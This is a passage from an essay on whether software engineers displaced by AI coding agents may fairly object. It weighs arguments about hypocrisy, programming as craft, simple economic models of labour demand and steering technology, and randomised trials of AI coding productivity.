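Engineers who object to being replaced may be accused of having done the same to others, and of having helped bring about their own replacement. Suppose a retailer's engineer once wrote a scheduling program that put twelve warehouse workers out of work, and took a bonus for it. The retailer now buys coding agents and dismisses half its engineers, including this one. If the engineer calls the manager heartless, the manager can bring up the warehouse workers. If the engineer also spent the past year demonstrating how much one person can do with an agent, the manager can add that the engineer helped make the dismissals possible.

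R. Jay Wallace explains why such a retort has some force in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). Everyone has an interest in avoiding blame. Hypocrites blame others while sheltering themselves from blame for the same conduct, as if their own interest mattered more. Wallace thinks this denies that people have equal moral standing. On his account, anyone who blames others also commits to examining their own conduct.

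Philosophers still disagree about whether Wallace's explanation is right. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends this type of account against critics who think hypocrites lose their standing for some other reason. The abstract of a 2025 talk at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* offers one alternative, that blame is properly a way of building a shared understanding of people's responsibilities and hypocrites misuse it. The practical advice for the retailer's engineer is probably the same under either explanation. An engineer who says "we did this to the warehouse staff, I was part of it, and it was wrong then too" applies one standard to everybody and invites the manager to do the same.

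The claim about standing therefore holds only against engineers who condemn the displacement of engineers but excuse their own part in displacing others. The manager presumably approved the warehouse program and so is no better placed to condemn the engineer, but the twelve warehouse workers can condemn both.

The charge of hypocrisy also restricts only blame, and most resistance doesn't depend on blaming anyone. An engineer can ask for six months' notice, vote for a strike or campaign for a tax on automation without accusing the employer of wrongdoing. Similarly, an engineer's past work automating warehouse jobs is a weak reason to refuse a request for severance pay.

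### Whether fairness requires engineers to accept displacement

Goedecke closes with a stronger claim, that engineers who think displacement is wrong should let it happen to them too. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because if displacing typists was wrong, displacing engineers does the same wrong to more people. Engineers who helped displace others can still object to being displaced, just as a manager who once forced staff to work unpaid overtime still has a right to be paid.

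A better version of the argument that engineers may not object would draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In 1955 he argued that people who benefit when others follow the rules of a joint enterprise owe it to those others to follow the rules too. Engineers gained from a rule that firms may automate anybody's job. Typists and travel agents put up with that rule, so on this argument engineers should put up with it now.

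Typists weren't partners with engineers in a joint enterprise, and most of them had no means of stopping the word processor. If engineers owe anyone, they owe the people they displaced, who get almost nothing when an engineer loses a job. The savings go to the employer, the AI company and their customers. An engineer who feels indebted to former typists would help them more by paying into a retraining fund than by accepting replacement.

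Fairness rules out asking for special treatment. An engineer who wants a ban on coding agents but is willing to build a system that replaces a retailer's support staff is asking for an exemption from a rule that applies to everyone else. It is not special treatment to want notice and severance for both programmers and support staff. Typists whose jobs were automated earlier may have had neither, but their bad treatment doesn't justify treating other workers the same way.

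### Engineers with an answer to the charge

Junior engineers can answer this objection most easily. Most typing pools closed before a 23-year-old graduate was born, and a graduate who can't find a first job hasn't earned anything from automating other people's work. Goedecke's concession about people who haven't profited fully exempts them. This is a serious gap in the objection, because an employer that needs fewer programmers may well start by hiring fewer graduates. The loom-maker essay shows that someone in this position can still side with automation, but its author can't give up the complaint on everyone else's behalf.

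Having profited from automation is too broad a test for who forfeits the right to complain. Everyone who books flights online has gained something from the decline of travel agencies, so by that test the support staff couldn't complain either. The test has to be narrower, something like being paid to displace workers when one could have earned a living another way. Many senior engineers meet it.

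An older engineer might answer that AI is replacing work faster and on a larger scale than earlier software did. Software took decades to eliminate typing pools, and a typist could often move to another office job. Language models took over most of the coding at Anthropic in little more than a year, and the same models can do much of the office work that a displaced programmer might otherwise look for. This difference matters if the principle is that people need time to adjust and other jobs to move to.

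But the engineer has to apply that principle to other people too. A 58-year-old travel agent in a small town may have had neither time to adjust nor other work to turn to in 2002. The support staff have at least as good a claim to protection as the engineer, since they probably have less money saved. So the reply supports slowing automation wherever the people displaced have no other work available, but it doesn't give engineers priority.

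*Looms & Agents*, an essay by a programmer who uses Claude, questions whether the loom comparison fits, because cloth needs little attention once sold, while software needs constant repair by people who understand its purpose. The author expects that some highly skilled engineers will still be needed to fix problems when all else fails, but admits that nobody knows how many. If this is right, the engineers who keep their jobs have less to complain about, but it doesn't help those whom employers no longer need.

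Other engineers have changed their minds. *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (Isserow and Klein, 2017) defines hypocrites as people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority. Isserow and Klein caution that a mismatch between words and actions doesn't by itself make someone a hypocrite, because people revise their moral views over time and sometimes give in to weakness. Someone who wrote scheduling software at 25 and regrets it at 45 isn't necessarily a hypocrite.

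Goedecke's suspicion about the timing is fair, because a change of heart is convenient when it arrives along with a threat to one's own salary. But people often learn how bad something is by suffering it themselves. A decent test of sincerity is what the engineer does when only other people's jobs are at stake. Regretting the travel agencies now requires no sacrifice, while turning down the support project, or arguing with the manager on behalf of the 34, could require a large one.

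Some engineers never approved of displacement. Goedecke himself mentions that the engineer who built VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, agonised over what it might do to bookkeepers. An engineer who has always worried about this is consistent in what they believe, but they still took the pay. Cohen's point about shared responsibility therefore applies to them, and they can condemn the practice if they include themselves in the criticism.

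Engineers can also object to the terms of automation without objecting to automation itself. Pragdave's *Be a Luddite* interprets the Luddites as opposing the way employers brought in the machines and wanting training and apprenticeships. An engineer could build labour-saving software for thirty years and hold this view consistently, provided they had argued for decent terms on those projects too. Probably few could show that they had, since few ever had the chance to meet the people their software replaced.

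### Programming as an art

An engineer could try to avoid this problem by arguing that programming deserves protection because of the kind of activity it is. In *Programming Isn't Special*, Glyph Lefkowitz (2026), whose essay Goedecke cites as an example of righteous anger about AI, argues that AI shouldn't produce art, that programming is art, and that AI therefore shouldn't produce programs.

Lefkowitz argues that code can be art even though most of it is dull and practical, because most art is dull and practical too. The critic John Berger mocked an art historian for gushing over a group portrait that a poor old painter had made because he needed the work and some officials wanted a picture. Novelists get more respect than advertising copywriters, but many famous writers have done both jobs, and Lefkowitz thinks the copywriting was good practice for their fiction.

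The essay's best example comes from Lefkowitz's own work. When a program requests something from another computer, the programmer has to specify what happens when the answer arrives and what happens if the request fails. Programmers used to do this by attaching two pieces of code to every request. This worked, but Lefkowitz found it ugly and invented `Deferred`, an object that stands in for an answer that hasn't arrived yet. Other programmers reworked the idea until it became part of JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Lefkowitz credits the tedium of writing the old code by hand for both the skill and the motivation to replace it.

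That is a good reason to let people do some tedious work, since people who never handle the details may not notice what needs improving. It is less clearly a reason to avoid automating such work. `Deferred` spared thousands of other programmers the same tedium, and few would say it harmed them. People who direct agents all day will presumably find other things annoying.

In *Reasons to dislike AI coding*, published three days before Lefkowitz's essay, software consultant Graham Lee (2026) attacked the premise that AI shouldn't make art. He argues that the position works only for those who already accept both that only people should make anything that could count as art and that AI, unlike earlier tools, puts too much distance between maker and work. He adds that customers typically pay for outcomes, not artworks, and that using a given program has the same outcome however it was made.

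Other programmers had made similar points in 2025. Ptacek has a small wood shop and would enjoy building a table, but when his office needs one, he buys it. He advises programmers who love the craft to "do it on your own time". Ronacher (2025), replying to an essay by Lefkowitz, distinguished useful output such as code from work meant to stir emotion, and said he didn't care how artistic the code behind an online shopping cart was.

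Lee is right that customers pay for outcomes, but this doesn't show that programming isn't art. A copywriter's clients also pay for outcomes, and Lefkowitz counts copywriting as art. Programming could have artistic value that no employer has reason to fund. Programmers could then pursue it at their own expense, much as most poets do.

Lee's remark about outcomes also covers less than it seems to, because a careful person and a coding agent may not write identical programs. In *Don't call yourself an artisanal programmer*, Purplesyringa (2026) refuses to use language models for this reason, arguing that tests, AI reviews and proof tools might get code 99% right but don't guarantee that it is easy to maintain or avoids relying on undocumented behaviour. Purplesyringa also dislikes the word "artisanal", because it makes handwritten code sound like a hobby and leaves the title of engineer to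 people who use AI.

This is a better argument to take to an employer, who has reason to want software that works. It is weaker where Purplesyringa relies on programmers simply knowing that their own careful code is correct, since programmers have often been sure of code that had bugs. It also supports writing code by hand only as long as people write better code than agents do, while Lefkowitz's argument would still apply if the agents' code were perfect.

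### Losing the craft and keeping the job

The art argument mostly isn't about jobs. For *Out of Place in My Own Work*, Russo (2026) interviewed 21 software engineers and found that AI tools had unsettled their sense of craft, identity and belonging. The engineers described a loss of meaning, and changes in how they concentrate and how teammates recognise their work. Russo calls this "AI-induced displacement", but it can happen to someone whose job is safe. Twenty-one interviews are too few to establish how common it is.

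Lee went through something similar without any AI. He had built his reputation on Objective-C, the language of early iPhone apps, and in 2014 Apple introduced Swift to replace it. *On taking developments in software engineering personally* (2026) describes how this contributed to his burnout and depression. He stopped working for a year, then took jobs far from his old field. It took him four years to engage with Apple developers again and eight to feel comfortable with Swift. Companies kept hiring people to write iPhone apps throughout, but Lee had lost his craft. He now calls his reaction long and unhealthy, and when AI tools arrived, he asked how he could use his skills alongside them.

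A firm could also eliminate jobs while leaving the craft intact, by dismissing half its programmers and letting the rest write every line by hand. A guaranteed lifetime job supervising AI agents would satisfy an engineer who only wants to keep earning, but not Lefkowitz.

The two concerns can still support the same demand. For example, a rule that people must write a company's code would also keep more engineers employed. If Gheaus and Herzog are right that a job should let people become excellent at something, engineers have a reason to bargain over which tasks go to agents, even when nobody's job is at risk.

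Appealing to craft doesn't answer the consistency objection, however. Lefkowitz's definition of art is broad enough to include copywriting and everyday code, so it surely includes typesetting, which is on Goedecke's list of industries that software automated away. Typesetters spent years learning to space letters and lines, and page-layout software replaced most of them. An engineer who thinks machines shouldn't take over a craft has to say the same about typesetting. A narrower definition that covered only exceptional code would avoid this problem, but it would leave out most of the code that employers pay engineers to write.

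## Productivity, consumer benefit and who pays: the economic theory

Even if engineers have every right to object to displacement, they may be wrong to think that stopping it would help. Most economists expect a ban on labour-saving technology to cost other people more than it saves the workers it protects. They also recognise that slowing or redirecting a technology makes sense under certain conditions, some of which AI may meet.

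### The usual case against blocking a machine

After the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned union leaders that automation would cause far worse unemployment than that of the 1930s. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* sets out the standard economic reply, using an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labour make 10 of each. A machine then halves the labour needed to make a hot dog. Five units of labour move from hot dogs to buns, and the same 30 units now make 15 of each. Everyone still works, and there is 50% more food. If the hot dog makers had blocked the machine, they would have kept their jobs, but everyone would have had less to eat.

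Something like this happened to farming. The MIT labour economist David Autor points out in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that about 35% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and about 1% in 2022. Americans didn't eat less, and much of the later work was in fields, such as software, that barely existed or did not exist in 1900.

The hot dog example assumes that people can change jobs freely and that bun-making isn't automated too. Readers of the Wiener article objected that hiring has costs, and that the wage at which everyone finds work might be a penny an hour. The example also describes a whole economy, where total employment can stay steady while one trade shrinks. Whether a particular trade shrinks depends mostly on customer demand.

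### How cheaper work can add jobs or remove them

In a simple model, labour is the only cost, competition forces firms to pass all savings on to buyers, and the price elasticity of demand is the same number, *e*, at every price. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. Each unit of the product takes *a* hours of labour, and the hourly wage is *w*.

1. The price equals the labour cost, so *p* = *w* × *a*.
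2. Buyers purchase *Q* = *k* × *p*^(−*e*) units, where *k* is a constant for the size of the market.
3. Total hours worked are *L* = *a* × *Q*. Substituting for *Q* and *p* gives *L* = *k* × *w*^(−*e*) × *a*^(1−*e*).

If the wage stays the same, employment therefore varies as *a*^(1−*e*). A tool that halves the labour per unit multiplies employment by 0.5^(1−*e*). With an elasticity of 0.5, this multiplier is about 0.71, so employment falls by about 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is about 1.41, so employment rises by about 41%. With an elasticity of 1, employment doesn't change.

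### Consumer surplus and the compensation test

Suppose a trade sells 1,000 units at $100 each, and all of that money goes on wages. A tool halves the labour needed for each unit, and the price falls to $50. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, sales rise to about 1,414 units. Buyers now spend about $70,700, so the wage bill has fallen by about $29,300 from its original $100,000.

Buyers save $50 on each of the 1,000 units they were already buying, or $50,000 in total. They also buy 414 more units at $50 each. Each of these units is worth between $50 and $100 to them, and the value above the price adds up to about $8,600. Consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, therefore rises by about $58,600.

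The change passes the compensation test, which economists took from 1939 work by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Buyers could pay the workers the full $29,300 and still be $29,300 better off. The test doesn't require them to actually pay, and nothing in the model makes them do so.

Other elasticities give different results for the same tool:

| Elasticity | Units sold at $50 | Change in wage bill | Gain to buyers |
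|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | −$50,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | −$29,300 | $58,600 |
| 1 | 2,000 | none | $69,300 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | +$41,400 | $82,800 |

The strongest economic argument against resistance is that workers who block the tool never save more in wages than buyers lose. When the elasticity *e* is below 1, buyers gain 1/(1−*e*) dollars for every dollar workers lose in wages. That is one dollar if demand doesn't respond to price at all, two dollars at an elasticity of 0.5 and five dollars at 0.8. At 1 or above, blocking the tool saves no wages.

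However, the test counts every dollar equally. If 1,000 buyers gain $59 each and one worker loses $29,300, the total is positive, but the buyers may hardly notice and the worker may lose a home. Someone who cares about welfare as well as totals could reasonably reject the change unless the worker gets some of the money.

### Demand for cloth, steel and software

In real markets, the elasticity of demand changes over time. In *AI and Jobs*, James Bessen (2018) used a more flexible version of the same model to explain why American textile, steel and car makers added jobs for decades while productivity rose rapidly, and then cut them. He estimated that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

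His explanation is that people value some uses of cloth more than others. Somebody with one set of clothes badly wants a second, and may want curtains if cloth gets cheap enough. As long as most people can't afford most of these uses, each price cut leads to many new purchases. Once they have nearly all the cloth they want, a further cut sells very little. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans bought about 100 times as much cloth, so the mills needed more people. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers making woven fabrics fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, though imports account for some of that.

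It is unclear where software is on this path. Autor described the demand for code in 2024 as "almost limitless", though he gave no estimate. He has a point, since plenty of small firms run on spreadsheets because they can't afford to have a proper program written. But even demand that looks limitless now can run out if the price falls far enough.

Bessen points out that faster progress creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and people are still needed. He also warns that AI could cut costs quickly enough to saturate some markets after a couple of decades. Coding agents may cut the cost of code as much in a few years as machines cut the cost of cloth in several decades. A programmer might then see both the boom and the decline in programming jobs within one career.

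Customer support looks less promising for its workers. People write to a retailer when a parcel is late, and cheaper replies won't increase the number of late parcels. The manager who expects to cut staff from 40 to six assumes, probably rightly, that the number of messages will barely change.

Demand for an industry's product also differs from demand for labour at one firm. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found that firms hired fewer technical staff after adopting an AI coding assistant, but cautioned that effects on individual firms may not add up to the effect on the whole market.

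### What the simple model leaves out

The model leaves out profits. Suppose the firm in the example faces little competition and keeps its price at $100. It still sells 1,000 units, but its wage bill halves to $50,000 and its owners keep the other $50,000. Buyers gain nothing, and more people lose their jobs than if the price had fallen. If those workers find no other work, their lost wages equal the owners' gain, so the change only breaks even on the compensation test. Anyone who defends automation by its benefit to consumers therefore has to show that consumers get the savings.

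The model also treats lost wages as the whole loss, which can overstate or understate the harm to a worker. Someone who finds a similar job within a month loses much less than a year's pay, while someone who has to retrain, move house or start again at the bottom may lose more. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but could force workers into disruptive moves to new industries. The model also leaves out the other goods of work that Gheaus and Herzog describe, such as skill and community.

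A bigger problem with applying the model to AI is its assumption that people do all the extra work. Mills had to hire when lower prices increased cloth sales, but an employer that sells more software because it is cheaper can give the extra projects to more AI agents. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that cheaper work expands an occupation only if demand is elastic and the technology is also a poor substitute for human skill.

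*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for openings. With an elasticity of 1.5, the simple model predicts more jobs, but in the simulation unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring accounts for more of the loss than layoffs. At an elasticity of 4, firms expand enough to take on both people and AI, and unemployment rises by only 0.7 points. These numbers depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show that an elasticity above 1, which protects workers when a tool only makes them faster, may be far from enough when the tool can also fill the new jobs.

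### Tasks, and machines that save very little

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale developed the most widely used alternative, which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* describes several effects of automation, three of which matter most here.

- **Displacement:** machines take over tasks that people did, which reduces the demand for labour.
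- **Productivity:** production gets cheaper, so people buy more of the product or have money left for other things. This raises the demand for labour in the tasks that machines can't do.
- **New tasks:** firms create work that didn't exist before and that people do better than machines, such as maintaining the new equipment.

Machines displace workers even when they save little, but the productivity effect depends on how much they save. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are only slightly better than the workers they replace "so-so technologies", and these can hurt workers most.

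The earlier example can show why. Sales again start at 1,000 units at $100 each, all of which goes to wages, but the elasticity is now a favourable 1.5. A machine takes over half the labour in each unit, which used to cost $50.

| What the machine charges for that work | New price | Units sold | Change in wage bill | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $95 | 1,080 | −$46,000 | $5,200 |
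| $13 | $63 | 2,000 | about none | $52,000 |
| $5 | $55 | 2,452 | +$22,600 | $69,700 |

All three machines take the same tasks from people. The one that costs $45 destroys almost half the work to save buyers 5%. Their $5,200 would cover the workers' loss only if the workers regained about 89% of the lost wages in other jobs. The machine that costs $5 leaves the trade employing more people than before. (Some of the money spent on machines pays the people who build them, but those are rarely the people who lost their jobs.)

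While there are still tasks only people can do, mediocre AI may be worse for workers than the most capable AI, which people tend to fear. A support system that annoys customers and saves the retailer 5% is a poor exchange for 34 jobs. The same goes for a coding agent that lets a firm dismiss half its engineers but leaves the rest to spend their time repairing its mistakes.

New tasks have done much to keep people employed. Autor notes that most present-day jobs are in specialities that arose with particular innovations, as air traffic control did with aviation and radar. He also says that recent evidence shows automation outpacing the creation of new work, and that the people who lose their expertise are unlikely to gain from the new demand. A support agent, for example, would need several years of training to become a data-centre electrician.

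Automation shifts income towards the owners of machines even when it helps workers. According to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, it always reduces labour's share of output. But workers can still earn more from a smaller share of a larger total, since 55% of $120 is more than 60% of $100. Assuming competitive markets, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, so more automation should raise pay there. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), however, AI always raises output per worker but raises wages only if it complements labour. Both results are about average wages, which can rise while programmers' wages fall.

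### When firms automate too much

Acemoglu and Restrepo also think firms may automate faster than is efficient, partly because of taxes. Suppose an employee earns $100 and payroll taxes bring the firm's cost to $125, while an untaxed machine does the same work for $110. The firm saves $15 by buying the machine, but society spends $110 on machinery to replace labour worth $100.

Employers may also want staff who are easier to replace. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) models workers whose specialised skills give them bargaining power. Firms in the model choose technology that weakens that power even when it makes production less efficient. A software company could similarly adopt coding agents mainly so that no engineer is indispensable, and might accept worse software because it saves enough on salaries. An engineer who resists this isn't holding back productivity,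 and customers may be better off if the resistance succeeds.

Cases like these give a reason to slow particular kinds of automation that doesn't depend on sympathy for the workers. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment with new methods, but that systematic distortions can send their efforts in the wrong direction.

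### The case for steering technology

Steering means encouraging technology that raises the demand for labour over technology that replaces it. Korinek and Stiglitz begin with a government that can redistribute money at no cost. Such a government should choose the technology that produces the most and share out the proceeds, so it has no reason to protect jobs for the sake of income. Real governments can't redistribute so easily, and one that can't redistribute at all may prefer technology that produces somewhat less but raises workers' pay.

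In their model of task automation, keeping automation slightly below the most productive level reduces output very little but shifts a lot of income from the owners of capital to workers. If capital makes up 40% of the economy's inputs and labour 60%, output is highest when machines do 40% of the tasks, and the owners of capital receive 40% of the output. If the government limits automation to 30% of tasks, total output falls by only about 2%, but workers' income rises by about 14% and the owners' falls by about 27%. The loss of output grows quickly as automation moves further from the most productive level.

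A tax on the owners that cost nothing to collect could give workers the same amount without losing the 2%. Steering is therefore a substitute for redistribution when redistribution doesn't happen. Korinek and Stiglitz find in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), the newer version of their paper, that steering does more good the less efficient the safety net is. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests judging an innovation by whether it complements workers, how much of its value goes to labour, how much demand grows when prices fall, and how well off the affected workers are.

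The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that help people do new things. A firm still needs the workers its machines augment, so those workers can demand a share of the gains. Workers who are replaced lose that bargaining power and may lose political power as a result. The trap is that they may then be unable to vote themselves a better deal.

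He also thinks imitation creates less value. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots and tunics but no vaccines or aeroplanes. This is a good argument for inventing new things, but it doesn't show that automating existing work is bad, because people who no longer have to make pots are free to work on vaccines.

### Whether anyone knows enough to steer

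Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that knowledge of costs, needs and opportunities is spread across millions of people and no central planner could collect it. Anyone who tries to steer technology needs this kind of knowledge, and also has to guess an invention's effects before people have used it much.

Navigation apps illustrate the difficulty. Korinek and Stiglitz list them among technologies that augment workers, because someone who doesn't know the streets can now drive for a living. Autor uses them as an example of automation, because London cab drivers spent years memorising those streets and the apps made that knowledge nearly worthless. Both descriptions are accurate, so a planner asked to approve the apps would have had to weigh the gains to new drivers and passengers against the losses to existing cab drivers.

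Forecasts are also often wrong. Bessen notes that software for searching legal documents seemed likely to replace paralegals, but their employment grew over the same period. He adds that forecasters of technological unemployment have consistently missed major new uses. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge practical difficulties and present their results as a guidepost. Some of their proposals, such as cutting taxes on labour so that the tax system stops favouring machines, need little foresight. Subsidies for "worker-friendly" AI need much more, and companies would soon label all their products that way to qualify.

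### Protected occupations and their customers

Even a well-informed planner would face pressure from people already in the job. They know who they are and have a lot to lose without protection, while each customer loses only a little from it and the people it keeps out of the trade are hard to identify. A policy meant to help workers can therefore protect those who already have jobs while harming customers and would-be entrants.

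Autor thinks this has happened in medicine, law and education, where "guilds of highly educated experts" hold on to decisions that others could make. He cites estimates that over four decades, American healthcare and education prices rose by around 200% and 600% relative to household incomes, and says the cost of such experts contributed. His best example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicine. Nurses and doctors created the role in the 1960s because there weren't enough primary care physicians, and had to fight the American Medical Association to change the rules on who could practise. By 2022 there were about 224,000 nurse practitioners, nearly three times as many as in 2011. If the Association had won, its members might have had less competition, and many patients would have waited longer.

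Autor includes software engineers among the experts whose monopoly AI could weaken. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, engineers who stopped the tool would keep $29,300 in wages and cost their customers $58,600. Those customers would include hospitals, charities and small shops, where many workers earn less than software engineers. A profession that resists AI to protect high salaries has to explain why these customers should pay for them.

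Software engineers are only partly comparable to doctors, because most engineers need no licence and can't stop anyone else from writing software. A few hundred engineers who negotiate with one company are not a guild. The accusation of acting like one fits a legal limit on AI-written code much better than a request for severance pay.

It also depends on what engineers ask for. In the example, delaying the tool for a year would preserve $29,300 in wages but cost buyers $58,600. Introducing the tool at once and paying the workers $29,300 would leave them just as well off for that year, and buyers would keep the other $29,300. Compensation is therefore better than delay in the model. In practice, some delay may be worth its cost when hundreds of people with the same skills would otherwise look for work in the same month, because a gradual change gives them time to find jobs.

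### AI that can do most of the work

All of these arguments leave people something useful to do. Economists have recently also considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute". In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), wages converge on the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. If $5,000 of compute can do what an engineer does in a year, an employer has no reason to pay the engineer more. This formalizes the worry about a penny an hour, though wages needn't fall that low.

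Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. Wages can hold steady while this happens, since a person who still earns $60,000 after the economy has grown a hundredfold has a far smaller share of it. He separates bottleneck work, which growth can't do without, from supplementary work, which it can. AI takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people, because the compute has better uses. As Fortune (2026) summarises the argument, much of what people do for a living isn't important enough to be worth replacing. People might keep those jobs, but they would have little power to stop the economy by striking.

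Labour does better if some essential task cannot be automated. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many physical skills are harder for machines than reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model with an essential physical task that only people can do. In the simplest version, people who do physical work keep a fixed share of income, however cheap cognitive work becomes. This would help plumbers and nurses but do little for programmers, who work mostly on a screen.

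If AI gets this far, the case for steering weakens. Korinek and Stiglitz find in their 2026 version that steering at first becomes more worthwhile as technology makes labour less valuable, but past a critical point its benefits decline and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Korinek's article describes steering as a way to gain time to build institutions that share the income from machines, such as public stakes in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, assess other options, including national investment funds and taxes on robots and compute. Resistance that delays displacement by five years is easier to justify if somebody uses that time to set up such a system, because otherwise the delay mostly postpones the same losses.

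### What an engineer can do that a government can't

Most of this theory is about governments, which can tax the winners and pay the losers. "Automate and compensate" is incomplete advice for engineers, because they can automate work but depend on a legislature that may never act to compensate the people who lose from it.

An employer may not be able to afford compensation for the staff it replaces. In the simple model, competition forces firms to pass all their savings on to buyers, which leaves nothing to fund it. A firm that gives displaced staff a year's pay then has higher costs than a rival that gives them nothing, so compensation requires a law or an agreement that also covers rivals. A firm with little competition keeps some of the savings as profit, and its staff can bargain for a share. Engineers at a dominant technology company therefore have a better chance of negotiating severance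 than those at a small software firm.

An engineer also knows things that a government doesn't. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that innovators may be the best people to predict how their inventions will affect workers. The retailer's engineer can test how many messages the support system really resolves, and how many customers give up and write again. If the system saves 5%, the task model gives the engineer a good reason to argue against it, and the manager may listen because the retailer would gain little. If it saves 80% and customers like it, there is little economic case for stopping it and a much stronger one for asking that some of the savings go to the 34 staff.

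Korinek asks how well off the affected workers are. This is uncomfortable for engineers who want protection, because a policy to help the workers who need it most would put support staff first. Many engineers at large technology companies also own shares in their employer, and those shares may rise in value as the company needs fewer people. Engineers who lose their jobs could recover part of the loss through their shares, which few support staff can do.

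## Experiments on how much AI helps, and what it costs in skill

The economic case against blocking a tool depends on how much labour the tool saves. In the worked example with a price elasticity of 0.5, halving the labour per unit gave buyers about $58,600 and cost workers $29,300 in wages. If the tool raised output per hour by 26%, buyers would gain about $22,000 and workers would lose about $11,000. If it made the work take 19% longer, buyers would lose about $18,000. Experiments with programmers have found effects on labour close to each of these three.

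Most of these experiments are randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who may use the AI tool, or on which tasks. With enough people or tasks, the groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference in results probably comes from the tool.

### The early Copilot trials

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Everyone had to write a small web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic tests, and those who finished sooner earned more. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 56%. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft.

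*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, calls this the most repeated productivity figure in the work it covers, and notes that every later study of a broader group found a smaller gain. For example, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers in which those with AI were about 21% faster.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of the largest trials, which covered 4,867 developers in ordinary working conditions at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave Copilot to a randomly chosen part of their staff and counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review. Developers who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests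 per week. Less experienced developers gained more, as they had in the freelance trial.

Attitudes toward Copilot changed during the Microsoft experiment. Only 8.5% of the developers who were offered it signed up in the first two weeks. By April 2023, so many people in the comparison group wanted it that the company ended the experiment early.

### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

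A small web server is an easy test for a language model, which has probably seen many similar programs in training. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested AI on much harder work. They recruited 16 programmers who had each spent about five years on a large open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's models of the time.

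Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that it would save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers who read a description of the experiment predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Programmers could choose not to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so those who knew when it helped should have been no slower than without it. Becker and colleagues think overconfidence contributed to the slowdown, along with the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size, which averaged over a million lines of code. The AI also missed unwritten conventions that the programmers knew, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

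This is a good reason to distrust engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, though they can also underestimate it. The freelancers in the 2022 trial guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. The sixteen people working on code they knew unusually well can't represent the profession, and the models they used are long out of date.

### When developers won't work without AI

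METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but it called these results an unreliable guide to the tools' real effect.

The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen themselves. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour,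 which probably made recruitment harder.

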